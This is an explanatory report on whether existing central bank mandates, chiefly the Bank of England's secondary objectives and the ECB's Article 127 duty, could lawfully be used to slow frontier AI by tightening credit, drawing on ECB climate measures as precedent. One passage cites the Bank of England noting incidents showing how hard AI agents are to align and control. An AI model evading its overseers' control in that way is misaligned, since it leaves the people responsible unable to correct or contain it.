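# Secondary objectives and remit letters: could existing central bank mandates authorise slowing AI?

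## What are secondary objectives and remit letters, and why might they matter for AI?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the economy. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks. A central bank's mandate is the set of goals the law requires it to pursue. Its primary objective is the goal it must put first, which in most countries is stable prices. A secondary objective is another goal in the same law, which the bank must pursue only as far as the primary objective allows. It is often to support the government's economic policy.

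"Economic policy" can mean almost anything, so someone has to specify what it covers. In the UK, the Treasury does this through remit letters. In these published letters, it tells a Bank of England committee what the government's economic policy is, or makes recommendations to the committee. In the EU, Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges the European Central Bank (ECB) to support the "general economic policies in the Union", but the EU has no equivalent of the remit letter. The US Congress has not given the Federal Reserve a duty to support general economic policy.

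A duty this open-ended can cover goals that its drafters never considered. Climate policy is the main example so far. Since 2026 there has also been reason to ask whether existing law would let a central bank help if its government wanted to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

### Why central banks get narrow mandates

In *Getting the right directions*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), Alan Taylor described mandates as devices that align a specialised institution with society's aims. His history of mandates centres on the inflation of the 1970s, when an energy shock that no central bank could have fully prevented fed into prices for years because policy had no clear goal and politicians had short-term reasons to avoid painful decisions. By the early 1990s, most advanced economies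 had settled on independent central banks with numerical inflation targets as the remedy.

Independence here means that a central bank chooses its instruments but not its goals. Taylor drew on work by the economists Debelle and Fischer, who argued for this division in 1994. How much unemployment to risk for lower inflation is a choice about values, so it belongs to elected politicians, while the bank decides the technical matter of how to reach the target. In the UK, the government sets the target, currently 2% inflation, and the MPC sets the interest rate.

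Another reason to keep the list of goals short is that a policymaker needs at least as many instruments as targets, a rule Taylor credited to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. A committee that has one interest rate and aims at two targets will eventually have to miss one. When the UK wanted its central bank to guard against financial crises as well as inflation, it created a new committee in 2013, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), with its own mandate.

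Secondary objectives fit awkwardly into this scheme because they add goals without adding instruments. Ranking the goals solves part of the problem. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) gives the FPC's objectives as contributing to financial stability "and, subject to that, supporting the economic policy of His Majesty's Government". Stability therefore takes priority in any conflict, but the wording doesn't specify how much the committee must do to support the government's policy when there is no conflict.

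### What an objective can and cannot do

Suppose a town council hires a librarian. Her contract requires her to keep the library open and its collection in good order and, subject to that, to support the council's policies. The council then decides to cut car traffic. She can put bicycle racks in the library yard, stock maps of the bus routes and move story hour away from the school run. She cannot close the street outside, even though that would cut traffic more than everything else she might try, because that power belongs to the highway authority. Her contract only gives her a reason to use the powers she already has.

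Central bank law distinguishes between powers and objectives. A power is a legal ability to act, such as setting a rate, making a rule or imposing a capital requirement. An objective guides how the bank uses its powers but does not give it new ones.

A weaker contract could have required the librarian only to have regard to traffic. She would then have to consider traffic when setting the opening hours, but could leave them unchanged. Lawyers call this a have-regard duty. If the council wrote to suggest closing on Saturdays, its letter would be a recommendation if she had to consider it and usually answer it, but could decline. It would be a direction if she had to close on Saturdays because the council told her to. Firm wording from a minister does not turn a recommendation into a direction, because the statute determines whether the recipient must comply.

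### How common the duty is

Dikau and Volz (2021), in *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance*, reviewed the mandates of 135 central banks. They took 126 from the April 2017 version of the International Monetary Fund's database of central bank laws and added those of nine central banks that had adopted green finance policies. Of the 135 banks, 54 (40%) had to support the government's policy, another 16 (12%) had an explicit goal of sustainable growth or development, and the remaining 65 (48%), including the Federal Reserve, had neither.

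Dikau and Volz studied how far central banks could go in addressing climate change. They concluded that the 54 with a duty to support government policy need no change of mandate once that policy includes climate goals, because the duty then covers those goals. The same reasoning applies to other government policy goals.

However, the figure of 54 overstates the number of separate legal duties. Twenty of the 54 are the ECB and the national central banks of the 19 countries that then used the euro, and for most of them Dikau and Volz quoted the same treaty clause. Their classification is also imprecise in places. They list Iceland's central bank both among those with a duty to support the government and among those without one. They list the Bank of Korea only among those without such a duty, although it must act "in harmony with the economic policy of the Government" where price stability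 permits.

The wording of the statutes varies more than the count suggests. Qatar's central bank must "act to implement" the state's general economic policy where this does not contradict its other objectives. Malawi's need only act "with due regard" to the government's economic policies, which is a have-regard duty. Ghana's must support government policy "independent of instructions from the Government", so the government cannot direct it. In Israel, the bank's own committee judges whether supporting the government would endanger price stability. The effect of a duty to support the government therefore depends largely on who defines the policy and who decides when other objectives override it.

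### Levers over the cost of credit

Central banks and bank supervisors affect the price of borrowing in several ways. The policy interest rate moves the cost of nearly all credit. A central bank can also buy bonds, which lowers the rate their issuers pay, and it chooses which assets to accept as collateral when it lends to commercial banks. Supervisors set capital requirements, the share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that it must fund with its owners' money. If the requirement is 10%, a £100 million loan needs £10 million of owners' money at a risk weight of 100% and £15 million at 150%. Owners expect a higher return than depositors do, so the higher risk weight makes the loan more expensive for the borrower. Small changes in requirements add up across a banking system. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England announced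 measures in November 2026 that would cut requirements by another 0.3 percentage points and free about £100 billion of lending capacity.

Some authorities have used these tools to favour particular sectors. Dikau and Volz recorded that the People's Bank of China began accepting certain green loans as collateral in 2018, and that Fiji's central bank has required banks to put 2% of deposits into renewable energy since 2012. Both measures steer credit towards an activity, whereas slowing AI would mean steering credit away from AI.

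Hungary's central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank, has used its existing powers to pursue a goal that parliament set. In May 2021, parliament voted to add support for the government's environmental policy to the bank's statutory objectives. Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2021) announced that the change would take effect on 2 August, without prejudice to price stability, and described the bank as the first European central bank with a green mandate. The bank then launched two programmes to promote green mortgage lending. It also lets banks hold less capital against green loans, and BCSDH's *MNB extends Green preferential capital requirement programme* reported that this now applies to loans made up to the end of 2027.

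But the capital discounts began in 2019, two years before parliament acted. The amendment gave the bank a firmer legal basis for tools it already had. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *World Environment Day* describes the mandate as explicit authority to pursue sustainability "with the means at its disposal". The bank already had a general duty to support the government's economic policy before 2021. Parliament may have thought that duty too vague to authorise a climate programme, or may only have wanted to remove doubt, so the amendment is weak evidence on whether a general duty would have been enough.

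### Why the question arises now

Central banks can use credit policy to influence companies that borrow. Bank supervisors have little influence over a company that pays for its data centres out of profits, but AI companies have been shifting quickly towards borrowing.

In the record of its September 2026 meeting, the FPC put global AI-related debt issuance at around $450 billion by early September. The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reported the figure alongside Morgan Stanley's estimate that it was more than double the total for all of 2025. The committee also cited a forecast by JP Morgan analysts that debt would fund about $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030, and one by Morgan Stanley that private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) would supply some $700 billion for data centres between 2026 and 2028.

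The Bank's November figures cover only the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest data centres. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that their AI-related bond issuance would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion. This figure measures existing obligations, whereas JP Morgan's $4.1 trillion is a forecast of new borrowing over five years.

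Other central banks have noticed the same build-up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Federal Reserve found about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear as debt on company balance sheets. The ECB observed in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI firms were still adding debt and that circular financing, in which companies in the sector fund one another's purchases, made real demand hard to gauge.

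AI companies can also raise money without borrowing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* called the biggest initial offering in history. More expensive credit would slow some AI companies much more than others.

People inside the industry also began asking for a way to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they warned that automated AI research might push capabilities ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing such development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached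 1,171.

Their employers went further on 12 September, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government authority to halt the development of dangerous models and having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic had also acted on its own, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

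Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there was still no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which carries an Axios article. It also reports the objection of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford such rules and start-ups cannot. The Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a US law more likely, according to The Business Times. None of the proposals in these accounts gives a central bank a role. The idea of using one arises because legislatures have been slow, and some central banks already have influence over credit and a duty to support government policy.

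### Four conditions, and a question of purpose

For a central bank to slow AI lawfully under its existing mandate, four things have to be true together.

1. The objective covers the goal. A duty to support "economic policy" has to be wide enough to include slowing a technology for the sake of safety.
2. Someone entitled to do so has specified the goal. An essay by a chief executive does not count, and whether a prime minister's speech does depends on the law in question.
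3. The institution holds a suitable power. It needs a lever that reaches the companies that build frontier AI, or the people who lend to them.
4. No other rule forbids the use of that power. North Macedonia's central bank, for instance, must support government policy in conformity with "open market economy and free competition", a phrase that a borrower singled out for dearer credit would be quick to cite.

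Much then depends on a measure's purpose. Strictly speaking, a measure counts as slowing AI only if its purpose is to reduce the pace of frontier AI development. A supervisor who fears that data-centre loans will go bad can make banks hold more capital against them. AI companies would then pay more to borrow, and some would build less, but slower AI would be a side effect of protecting the lenders.

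Central banks and supervisors can protect lenders under objectives they already have, without relying on a secondary one. Dikau and Volz counted 33 central banks that had begun to address climate risks or sustainability although their mandates mentioned neither sustainability nor support for the government. A bank supervisor worried about AI debt is in a similar position.

A capital surcharge meant to protect lenders might look the same on paper as one meant to slow AI, but its size and timing would differ. A supervisor protecting lenders would have no reason to keep raising the surcharge once banks could absorb the likely losses, and would lower it if AI companies turned out to be very profitable. A government trying to slow AI would want the surcharge to be highest in that case, because profitable companies with good credit can build fastest. The two policies also respond to different fears.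 In November 2026 the Bank of England warned of strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, whereas the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared that AI would succeed too quickly.

They overlap in one place. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. A supervisor can respond by requiring banks to strengthen their defences. Restricting finance for the companies that develop the models would go much further, and the supervisor would have to show that its stability objective, or some other part of its mandate, allowed this.

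## What does Article 127 require the ECB to support, and who decides?

A euro area official who wanted to use central bank powers to restrict finance for AI developers would look for authority in the first paragraph of *Article 127*. Its first sentence makes price stability the primary objective. The second sets the secondary objective, which is that the central banks "shall support" general economic policies in the Union, "without prejudice" to price stability, to help achieve the EU's aims under Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union. The last requires them to respect the principle of an open market economy with free competition.

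Article 127 binds the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the EU's national central banks. The ECB's Governing Council makes the decisions. It is made up of the ECB's six Executive Board members and the governors of the euro area's national central banks.

The treaties do not define "general economic policies". Three ECB staff lawyers, Ioannidis, Hlásková Murphy and Zilioli (2021), analysed the paragraph phrase by phrase in *The mandate of the ECB*, which they wrote for the bank's 2020–21 strategy review. The ECB published the paper as staff input rather than as its own position, but the Governing Council drew on it in the review.

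### What the words require

"Without prejudice" means that price stability takes priority over the secondary objective. Suppose the ECB wants to raise inflation by buying €10 billion of corporate bonds, and two selections of bonds would raise it equally. If one selection fits the EU's energy policy better, then on the lawyers' reading the ECB must choose it, other things being equal. If instead one selection would do more to bring inflation to target, the ECB must choose that one, whatever it means for energy policy.

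It is less clear whether the ECB may act on the secondary objective alone. On one reading, it may support economic policy only through action that it is also taking for price stability. Ioannidis and colleagues found it more plausible that the ECB could base a measure solely on the secondary objective, as long as the measure did not harm price stability. They reasoned that a rule about which objective comes first would be pointless if the two could never diverge. Such a measure would still have to use the instruments of monetary policy, because the ECB has no others for this purpose. Under this broader reading, the ECB could change its collateral rules to support a policy of slowing AI, whereas under the narrower one it could only adjust the details of operations that it needed anyway.

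The word "shall" makes support a duty, but "support" means that the ECB may only help with policies that others have made, not make its own. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that some policies are too vague for the ECB to support. If politicians merely called for "social justice", the ECB would have to make policy itself by deciding what was just. They allowed that this might change if the competent institutions specified the means or set precise criteria. A declaration that AI should advance "at a responsible pace" would raise the same problem, because the ECB would have to decide what pace was responsible and which companies were exceeding it. A law that set out which models developers must not train, and until when, would leave the ECB far less to decide.

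The phrase "general economic policies" has a narrow and a broad reading. The narrow reading covers only policies directed at balanced growth and leaves out employment, social policy and the environment, which have their own titles in the treaty. The broad reading covers any EU or national policy with a general economic dimension, including regulation, especially the rules of the EU's internal market. Ioannidis and colleagues found support for the broad reading in Articles 120 and 121(2), which tie member states' economic policies to the EU's wider aims, including environmental and social ones. Lastra and Alexander (2020), in *The ECB Mandate*, an analysis for the European Parliament, also read the phrase broadly and listed employment, growth, climate change and environmental quality among the policies it covers.

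Even on the broad reading, the word "general" poses a difficulty for slowing AI. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, general policies are not limited to individual member states or specialised industry sectors. A policy of slowing frontier AI would bind only the few companies that build the most capable models. Its defenders could answer that AI affects the whole economy and that climate policy also falls hardest on a few industries. But climate policy limits emissions wherever they arise, whereas a frontier AI policy would limit one activity of one industry. The ECB would have an easier case if the restriction were part of a wider economic programme.

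The treaty refers to policies "in the Union", not "of the Union", because the member states kept control of economic policy when they handed over monetary policy. As van 't Klooster and de Boer (2022) point out in *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate*, the EU therefore has no single economic policy for the ECB to support. The ECB has to work out the general direction of many national policies, which the member states coordinate at EU level. No finance ministry can tell the ECB which policy to support, as the Treasury does for the Bank of England. If France alone decided to slow AI, that would not be a general policy for the ECB to support.

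Article 127 refers to the aims in Article 3, which include balanced growth, full employment, social progress and a high level of environmental protection. The ECB supports the policies through which other institutions pursue those aims, not the aims themselves. Ioannidis and colleagues added that the ECB should not support policies that are incompatible with the EU's objectives, but conceded that incompatibility may be hard to show in practice. An opponent of slowing AI would quote Article 3(3), which says the Union "shall promote scientific and technological advance". A supporter could answer that the same provision also calls for sustainable development and social progress, and that elected institutions decide how to balance these aims.

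### The open-market principle

Ioannidis and colleagues took the open-market sentence to mean that the ECB should not unduly disrupt markets or restrict competition. In their view, the ECB may still interfere with a market if its primary or secondary objective requires it, provided that the interference is proportionate and the ECB has considered whether less onerous means would do.

The ECB took the same line in its *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* (2026), where it wrote that the principle does not prohibit it from influencing market processes. It can also depart from market neutrality, the practice of designing its bond purchases to distort relative prices as little as possible, when its objectives or risk management require it.

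Under a separate rule of equal treatment, the ECB must treat comparable issuers alike unless it can objectively justify a difference. If it refused an AI developer's bonds as collateral while accepting those of a software company with the same credit rating, it would need a reason. Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that the ECB has no general mandate to remedy market failures, so it could not justify the refusal simply by arguing that AI developers impose risks on everyone else that their bond prices do not reflect. The justification would have to come from a policy that another institution had already adopted.

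### How the ECB may choose among policies

The treaties do not rank the policies that the ECB must support, and it cannot support all of them at once. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that the ECB has discretion as long as it can justify its choice, and proposed five criteria:

- The priorities of the political institutions. The main ones are the European Council, where heads of government meet, the Council of the EU, where ministers meet, and the European Parliament. The Commission's priorities can also be relevant. These institutions express priorities chiefly by passing laws and entering international agreements, though the Council's economic policy guidelines also matter a great deal.
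- Closeness to price stability. The ECB may prefer policies on which its own work gives it expertise, and must leave out any that would endanger stable prices.
- Precision. The less a policy leaves for the ECB to decide, the better it fits a supporting role.
- Importance for the aims in Article 3. A policy on which all the other aims depend has a stronger claim.
- Backing from the treaties' cross-cutting clauses, which require the EU to take certain concerns into account in everything it does. These are have-regard duties.

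A plan to slow AI could meet the tests of political priority and precision if the EU passed a clear enough law. It would do worse on expertise, because the ECB's economists have no special knowledge of how dangerous an AI model is. The cross-cutting clauses would not help much either, since they cover matters such as employment, equality, human health and environmental protection, and none deals with the pace of technology.

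The Governing Council makes the final choice and may also add its own criteria, so it has a large say in what its duty requires.

### A duty the ECB long left alone

For most of its history the ECB hardly mentioned the secondary objective. Van 't Klooster and de Boer searched more than 2,500 speeches by members of its Governing Council between 1997 and the start of the strategy review in 2020. The phrase "primary objective" occurred in 441 of them. Only ten referred explicitly to a secondary objective, and five of those dated from 1998 and 1999.

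The two scholars also asked the ECB for its internal papers on the subject and obtained a seven-page note from January 2002 by the bank's economics department, which Otmar Issing then led. According to the note, monetary policy can push output above its long-run potential only briefly, because people come to expect higher inflation and the gains in output and jobs disappear. The ECB would therefore do most for growth and employment by keeping prices stable. By this argument, the secondary objective would never change a decision. The note also denied that the ECB had any objective besides price stability.

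Van 't Klooster and de Boer replied that this reasoning suited a bank that only set one interest rate, but since the financial crisis the ECB had also been buying bonds on a huge scale. A price stability target does not determine which bonds to buy, although the choice affects governments, house prices and the environment. In *The ECB Cannot Ignore its Secondary Mandate* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), they called the ECB's neglect of the duty illegal and said it should act on the duty and explain how it was doing so.

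Van 't Klooster and de Boer also acknowledged why the ECB had kept quiet. The duty is binding, but its content is indeterminate, and the bank may only support economic policies, not make them. To carry out the duty, the ECB has to decide what it requires, but in doing so it risks making economic policy without the authority to. They called this a paradox and proposed that elected institutions decide what the duty requires.

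*Climate change and the mandate of the ECB*, a 2022 article by Zilioli and Ioannidis in the *Common Market Law Review*, took a middle position. Kreuzhuber (2025), in *Legal considerations regarding the European Central Bank's (new) monetary policy strategy*, cites it for the view that the ECB may support a policy direction only after the responsible policymaker has set it. The article does not independently confirm the ECB lawyers' reading, because Zilioli and Ioannidis also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

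Claudia Wutscher, a legal scholar in Vienna, takes a more restrictive view in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, arguing that proportionality, fundamental rights and the available instruments all limit what the secondary objective can do. She considers these limits useful because she thinks important decisions about redistribution should stay with bodies that have more democratic legitimacy than the ECB, which is independent and answers only weakly to voters.

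De Boer, van 't Klooster, the ECB's lawyers and Kreuzhuber all accept that the secondary objective binds the ECB and that the ECB may not use it to make policy. On their reading, the Governing Council could not decide by itself that frontier AI was advancing too fast and use the secondary objective to slow it, even if that judgement were well founded. They disagree about how politicians may tell the ECB what to support.

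### Can Parliament and the Council fill in the content?

Article 130 of the same treaty protects the ECB's independence. The bank may not seek or take instructions from EU institutions or national governments in carrying out its tasks, and they must not seek to influence the members of its decision-making bodies. The article makes no exception for the secondary objective.

Van 't Klooster and de Boer nevertheless propose that the political institutions specify what the ECB should support. One route is the Council's broad economic policy guidelines under Article 121(2). These are non-binding recommendations, and Parliament is only informed of them. The other is Parliament's yearly resolution on the ECB's annual report. Parliament could use it to set out how it reads the secondary objective, and its committee could then question the ECB's president on that reading at the quarterly hearings.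 In 2021, the Brussels think tank Bruegel also published a proposal that political institutions rank the secondary goals. *Secondary objectives of the European Central Bank and economic growth* instead looks for a ranking in the member states' human rights obligations concerning a healthy environment.

Van 't Klooster and de Boer defend their proposal by pointing to other treaty articles that give politicians some access to the ECB. The President of the Council may attend Governing Council meetings and submit a motion for deliberation. The Council may further define the ban on central bank financing of governments. They also cite a 2002 opinion by Francis Jacobs, an Advocate General, who advised the EU's Court of Justice on how to decide cases. Jacobs wrote that independence did not mean total isolation, and that the treaty prohibited only influence that could undermine the ECB's ability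 to carry out its tasks with a view to price stability.

Kreuzhuber is not persuaded. She considers guidance from Parliament on the secondary objective problematic because it may amount to influencing the ECB's decision-makers. Article 130 gives her some support, since it forbids attempts to influence them as well as instructions. If the ECB adopted each new political priority soon after politicians announced it, investors might also begin to doubt that it would resist political pressure on interest rates, even if nobody had given it an order.

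Still, the case for non-binding guidance is stronger. The ECB cannot support policies without knowing what they are, and it can learn this only from what the responsible institutions adopt and publish. Kreuzhuber herself requires the policymaker to set the direction first. Article 130 is more naturally read as aimed at pressure over how the ECB uses its powers. A Council guideline stating that the EU intended to slow frontier AI would describe a policy, whereas a demand that the ECB stop accepting AI companies' bonds as collateral would concern the bank's own operations and come much closer to an instruction.

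Parliament already gives the ECB guidance, which in practice works as a recommendation. In a resolution of 10 February 2026, it invited the ECB to address market failures while respecting market neutrality and remaining as apolitical as possible. The ECB replied point by point, as it has done each year since 2016, and defended its view that it may depart from neutrality.

The two halves of Parliament's invitation conflict, because a bank that corrects market failures will often have to treat some companies differently from others. Parliament has also asked the ECB to do less. Positive Money, a campaign group, criticised a last-minute amendment saying that the ECB "should only consider" the effects of climate change from a price stability perspective. An annual resolution could in principle set out a policy on AI for the ECB to support, but so far Parliament has used its influence partly to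 narrow the secondary objective.

### What the courts have decided

The Court of Justice has ruled several times on the boundary between monetary and economic policy. In *Pringle* (2012), a case about the euro area's permanent rescue fund, it drew that boundary by looking at a measure's objectives and instruments. Economic side effects do not turn a monetary measure into an economic one.

*Gauweiler* (2015) concerned the ECB's offer during the euro crisis to buy the bonds of governments that had accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. Opponents argued that the offer unlawfully suspended market mechanisms. The court accepted that the ECB was protecting the channels through which its decisions reach the economy, and that it could not keep prices stable without them.

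*Weiss* (2018) concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which the ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds to bring inflation back towards 2%. The court held that a central bank cannot influence inflation without affecting the real economy. The ECB may therefore take measures whose economic effects it foresees and accepts.

These rulings would protect a measure that served price stability and happened to slow AI, such as an interest rate rise to control inflation that also led AI companies to borrow less. Because the court looks at objectives, the rulings would not protect a measure whose purpose was to slow AI, and the ECB would have to defend it under the secondary objective.

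The ECB would also have to show that the measure was proportionate. In *Gauweiler* and *Weiss*, the court asked whether the bond purchases were suitable for their objective and whether they went manifestly beyond what was necessary. It also noted that the ECB had weighed the interests involved. The court gave the ECB wide discretion on technical questions and would intervene only for a manifest error, but it required the bank to examine the relevant facts carefully and give adequate reasons. Ioannidis and colleagues warned that the ECB might have to meet a heavier burden if it relied on the secondary objective, because its role there is only to support. For AI, even suitability could be hard to prove, since the richest developers do not depend on borrowing.

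On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that the same bond purchases exceeded the ECB's powers, although the Court of Justice had already upheld them. Van 't Klooster and de Boer describe the judgment as essentially requiring the ECB to explain better why the purchases were proportionate, given their large economic effects. The judgment also raised a democratic concern about the reach of an unelected bank.

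Lawyers widely criticised the judgment for its reasoning and for the damage it did to the EU's legal order. Oxford Law Blogs' *Why a Recent Judgment by the German Bundesverfassungsgericht Might Introduce Climate Change* (2020) nonetheless drew from it the useful lesson that the ECB should be more open about how it conducts monetary policy. De Boer and van 't Klooster agreed that the German court was right to question the ECB's narrow focus on prices, but they rejected its view that the bank should keep the economic effects of its policy to a minimum. They thought some of those effects, such as stable funding for governments, were better understood as fulfilling the secondary objective. A measure to slow AI would be especially vulnerable to the German court's approach because the measure's whole purpose would be its economic effects.

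No court appears to have decided how far the secondary objective reaches. In *Weiss*, which came closest, the court inferred from the treaty's wording on support for economic policies that its drafters had not intended an absolute separation between economic and monetary policy. But the court decided the case on price stability and did not say whether the ECB could act on the secondary objective alone. In 2021, Ioannidis and colleagues said the argument that it could was untested. Kreuzhuber accepts that argument and cites the ECB's 2022 decision to take climate into account in its corporate bond purchases as evidence of the bank's own view, though the decision cannot settle whether that view is correct.

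### Does the duty extend to bank supervision?

The ECB also supervises banks, and capital requirements can influence lending to AI companies more directly than the policy interest rate can. Its supervisory authority comes from Article 127(6), which allows the Council, acting unanimously, to give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks and other financial institutions, except insurers. The Council used this power in 2013 to adopt Regulation 1024/2013, which set up the Single Supervisory Mechanism and is known as the SSM Regulation.

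Ioannidis and colleagues note that the regulation has its own aims for supervision, including the stability of the financial system in the EU and in each member state. It also gives the ECB certain macroprudential tools. But they stress that it confers specific tasks rather than a general responsibility for financial stability, and they do not mention support for general economic policies among the supervisory aims.

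One could argue that the secondary objective applies to supervision anyway. Article 127(1) does not confine it to monetary policy, and Ioannidis and colleagues accept in one passage that the ECB may support economic policies while carrying out its other treaty-defined tasks. But elsewhere they connect the duty to the "monetary functions and operations" of the central banks, because it is in the treaty's chapter on monetary policy. Paragraph 6 is in that chapter too, so the duty's placement there does not settle whether it covers supervision.

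The regulation is the safer guide because it gives the ECB its power to set capital requirements for individual banks. Even if the secondary objective applied, it could only influence how the ECB used that power within the regulation's limits. An ECB supervisor who raised capital requirements on loans to AI companies would have to justify the increase by the risk to the banks or to the financial system, and an EU policy of slowing AI would not be enough.

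## What has the ECB done for climate policy, and on what legal footing?

The ECB has come closest to acting on its secondary objective in its climate measures. Since 2021 it has changed its corporate bond purchases and how much it lends against some assets. But it justified most of these changes on the grounds of price stability and its own exposure to losses, which limits their value as a precedent for slowing AI.

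### The 2021 strategy review

In January 2020 the ECB began its first strategy review since 2003. On 8 July 2021 the Governing Council announced a new strategy with a symmetric inflation target of 2%. The strategy also built climate considerations into the ECB's work on price stability, as Agence Europe's *Institution approves its new monetary policy strategy* reported. The Council planned its next assessment for 2025, according to Debrecen Sun's *ECB’s Governing Council approves its new monetary policy strategy*.

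In a climate action plan published the same day, the ECB (2021) gave two reasons connected with its primary objective. Climate change and the move away from fossil fuels affect inflation, output and investment, and therefore the outlook for prices. They can also reduce the value of assets held by the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). The ECB also referred to its obligations under the treaties but did not name the secondary objective, and stressed that governments and parliaments had the primary responsibility for climate policy.

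*Enhancing Climate Resilience of Monetary Policy Implementation in the Euro Area*, an ECB staff paper by Aubrechtová, Heinle and colleagues, describes how the bank chose its climate measures. It drew up a long list of options and tested each against its objectives, the general principles of EU law and the practical needs of monetary policy. Protecting the Eurosystem from financial risk came under the primary objective, and encouraging companies and investors to speed up the green transition came under the secondary one.

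Two of the options that fared badly matter for AI. One was to exclude groups of issuers from bond purchases or from the collateral that banks may pledge. The staff objected that this could tighten financial conditions in some sectors and leave banks short of collateral. They preferred incentives, which left companies free to choose and kept the ECB within its role. The other option was cheap central bank lending tied to green loans, which the ECB left out of its plan because of operational and legal difficulties. A central bank that wanted to slow AI would be trying to tighten finance for one sector, which is an effect the staff counted against exclusions.

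### Tilting the bond purchases

The ECB set up its corporate sector purchase programme in 2016 to make borrowing easier for euro area companies. It bought bonds largely in proportion to how much each company had issued, in keeping with market neutrality. This favoured industries that issue many bonds. According to ClientEarth (2022), an environmental law charity, more than half of the programme's €345 billion of holdings came from carbon-intensive sectors. The French bank Natixis reported that by 2021 replacing neutrality with "market efficiency" had support on the ECB's Executive Board. Supporters argued that a programme that copies the market also copies its failure to price in the cost of emissions.

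In July 2022 the ECB decided to tilt its corporate bond purchases towards companies with better climate performance, starting that October (ECB, 2022). The Eurosystem owned more than €385 billion of corporate bonds at the time, according to ESG Today's *ECB Introduces Climate Scores to Decarbonize €387 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio*.

Each company received a climate score made up of three parts, which the ECB set out in the ECB's *Frequently asked questions on incorporating climate change considerations into corporate bond purchases*:

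- Past emissions. The ECB looked at a company's emissions intensity and how fast it was falling, and compared the company both with others in its sector and with all eligible issuers. It used company figures for direct emissions and purchased energy, but sector averages for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, because company data on those were too poor.
- Targets. Companies scored better if they had ambitious, science-based targets that a third party had validated, and if they were meeting them.
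- Disclosure. Companies scored better if they published complete emissions data and had them verified. Those that reported none received the lowest mark for both disclosure and targets.

The ECB then tilted the benchmark that guided its purchases towards companies with higher climate scores. Previously, the benchmark had weighted companies roughly by the amount of bonds they had outstanding. The ECB could also buy only shorter-dated bonds from companies with low scores. It excluded no sector and sold no bonds because of a low score, though it could stop buying from a company until its score improved. It kept the scores secret. In February 2023 it decided to strengthen the tilt.

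The tilt affected only new purchases. The ECB stopped reinvesting the money from maturing bonds in its main asset purchase programme in July 2023, so the tilt operated there for only nine months. In the smaller pandemic programme it lasted until the end of 2024. The carbon intensity of the holdings fell, but ABN AMRO's *ECB expands climate reporting to other monetary portfolios* attributes this mainly to the companies' own efforts and notes that the decline began in 2018, well before the tilt.

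The ECB said the tilt was meant to reduce the climate-related financial risk on the Eurosystem's balance sheet and, "with reference to our secondary objective", to support the green transition in line with the EU's climate neutrality goals. When the ECB (2022) published the details in September, it gave both reasons again and repeated that monetary policy alone would determine how many corporate bonds it bought in total.

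One small part of the scheme is hard to explain by risk. When the ECB bought newly issued bonds, it gave preference to green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. But it said the financial risk depended on the company issuing the bond, and a company's green bond is normally about as safe as its ordinary bond. The ECB justified the preference by the importance of green bonds in funding the transition. This sounds like the secondary objective, although the ECB didn't name it there. The preference mostly affected which of a company's bonds the ECB bought, because its total purchases from each company still followed the tilted benchmark.

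### Lowering the value of collateral

The Eurosystem values the assets that banks pledge as collateral below their market price. The difference, called a haircut, protects the Eurosystem if a bank fails and the collateral has to be sold. In July 2025 the ECB (2025) announced a further reduction, called the climate factor, for bonds and other marketable assets issued by non-financial companies. Its size depends on how badly the company's sector did in a climate stress test of the Eurosystem's balance sheet, the company's own climate score and the asset's remaining maturity.

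The climate factor took effect on 15 June 2026. In July, the ECB (2026) decided to extend it to certain loans to companies, no earlier than the end of 2027, and disclosed that the factor would reduce an asset's collateral value by at most 5%. A bond that would otherwise count for €90 million as collateral would still count for at least €85.5 million.

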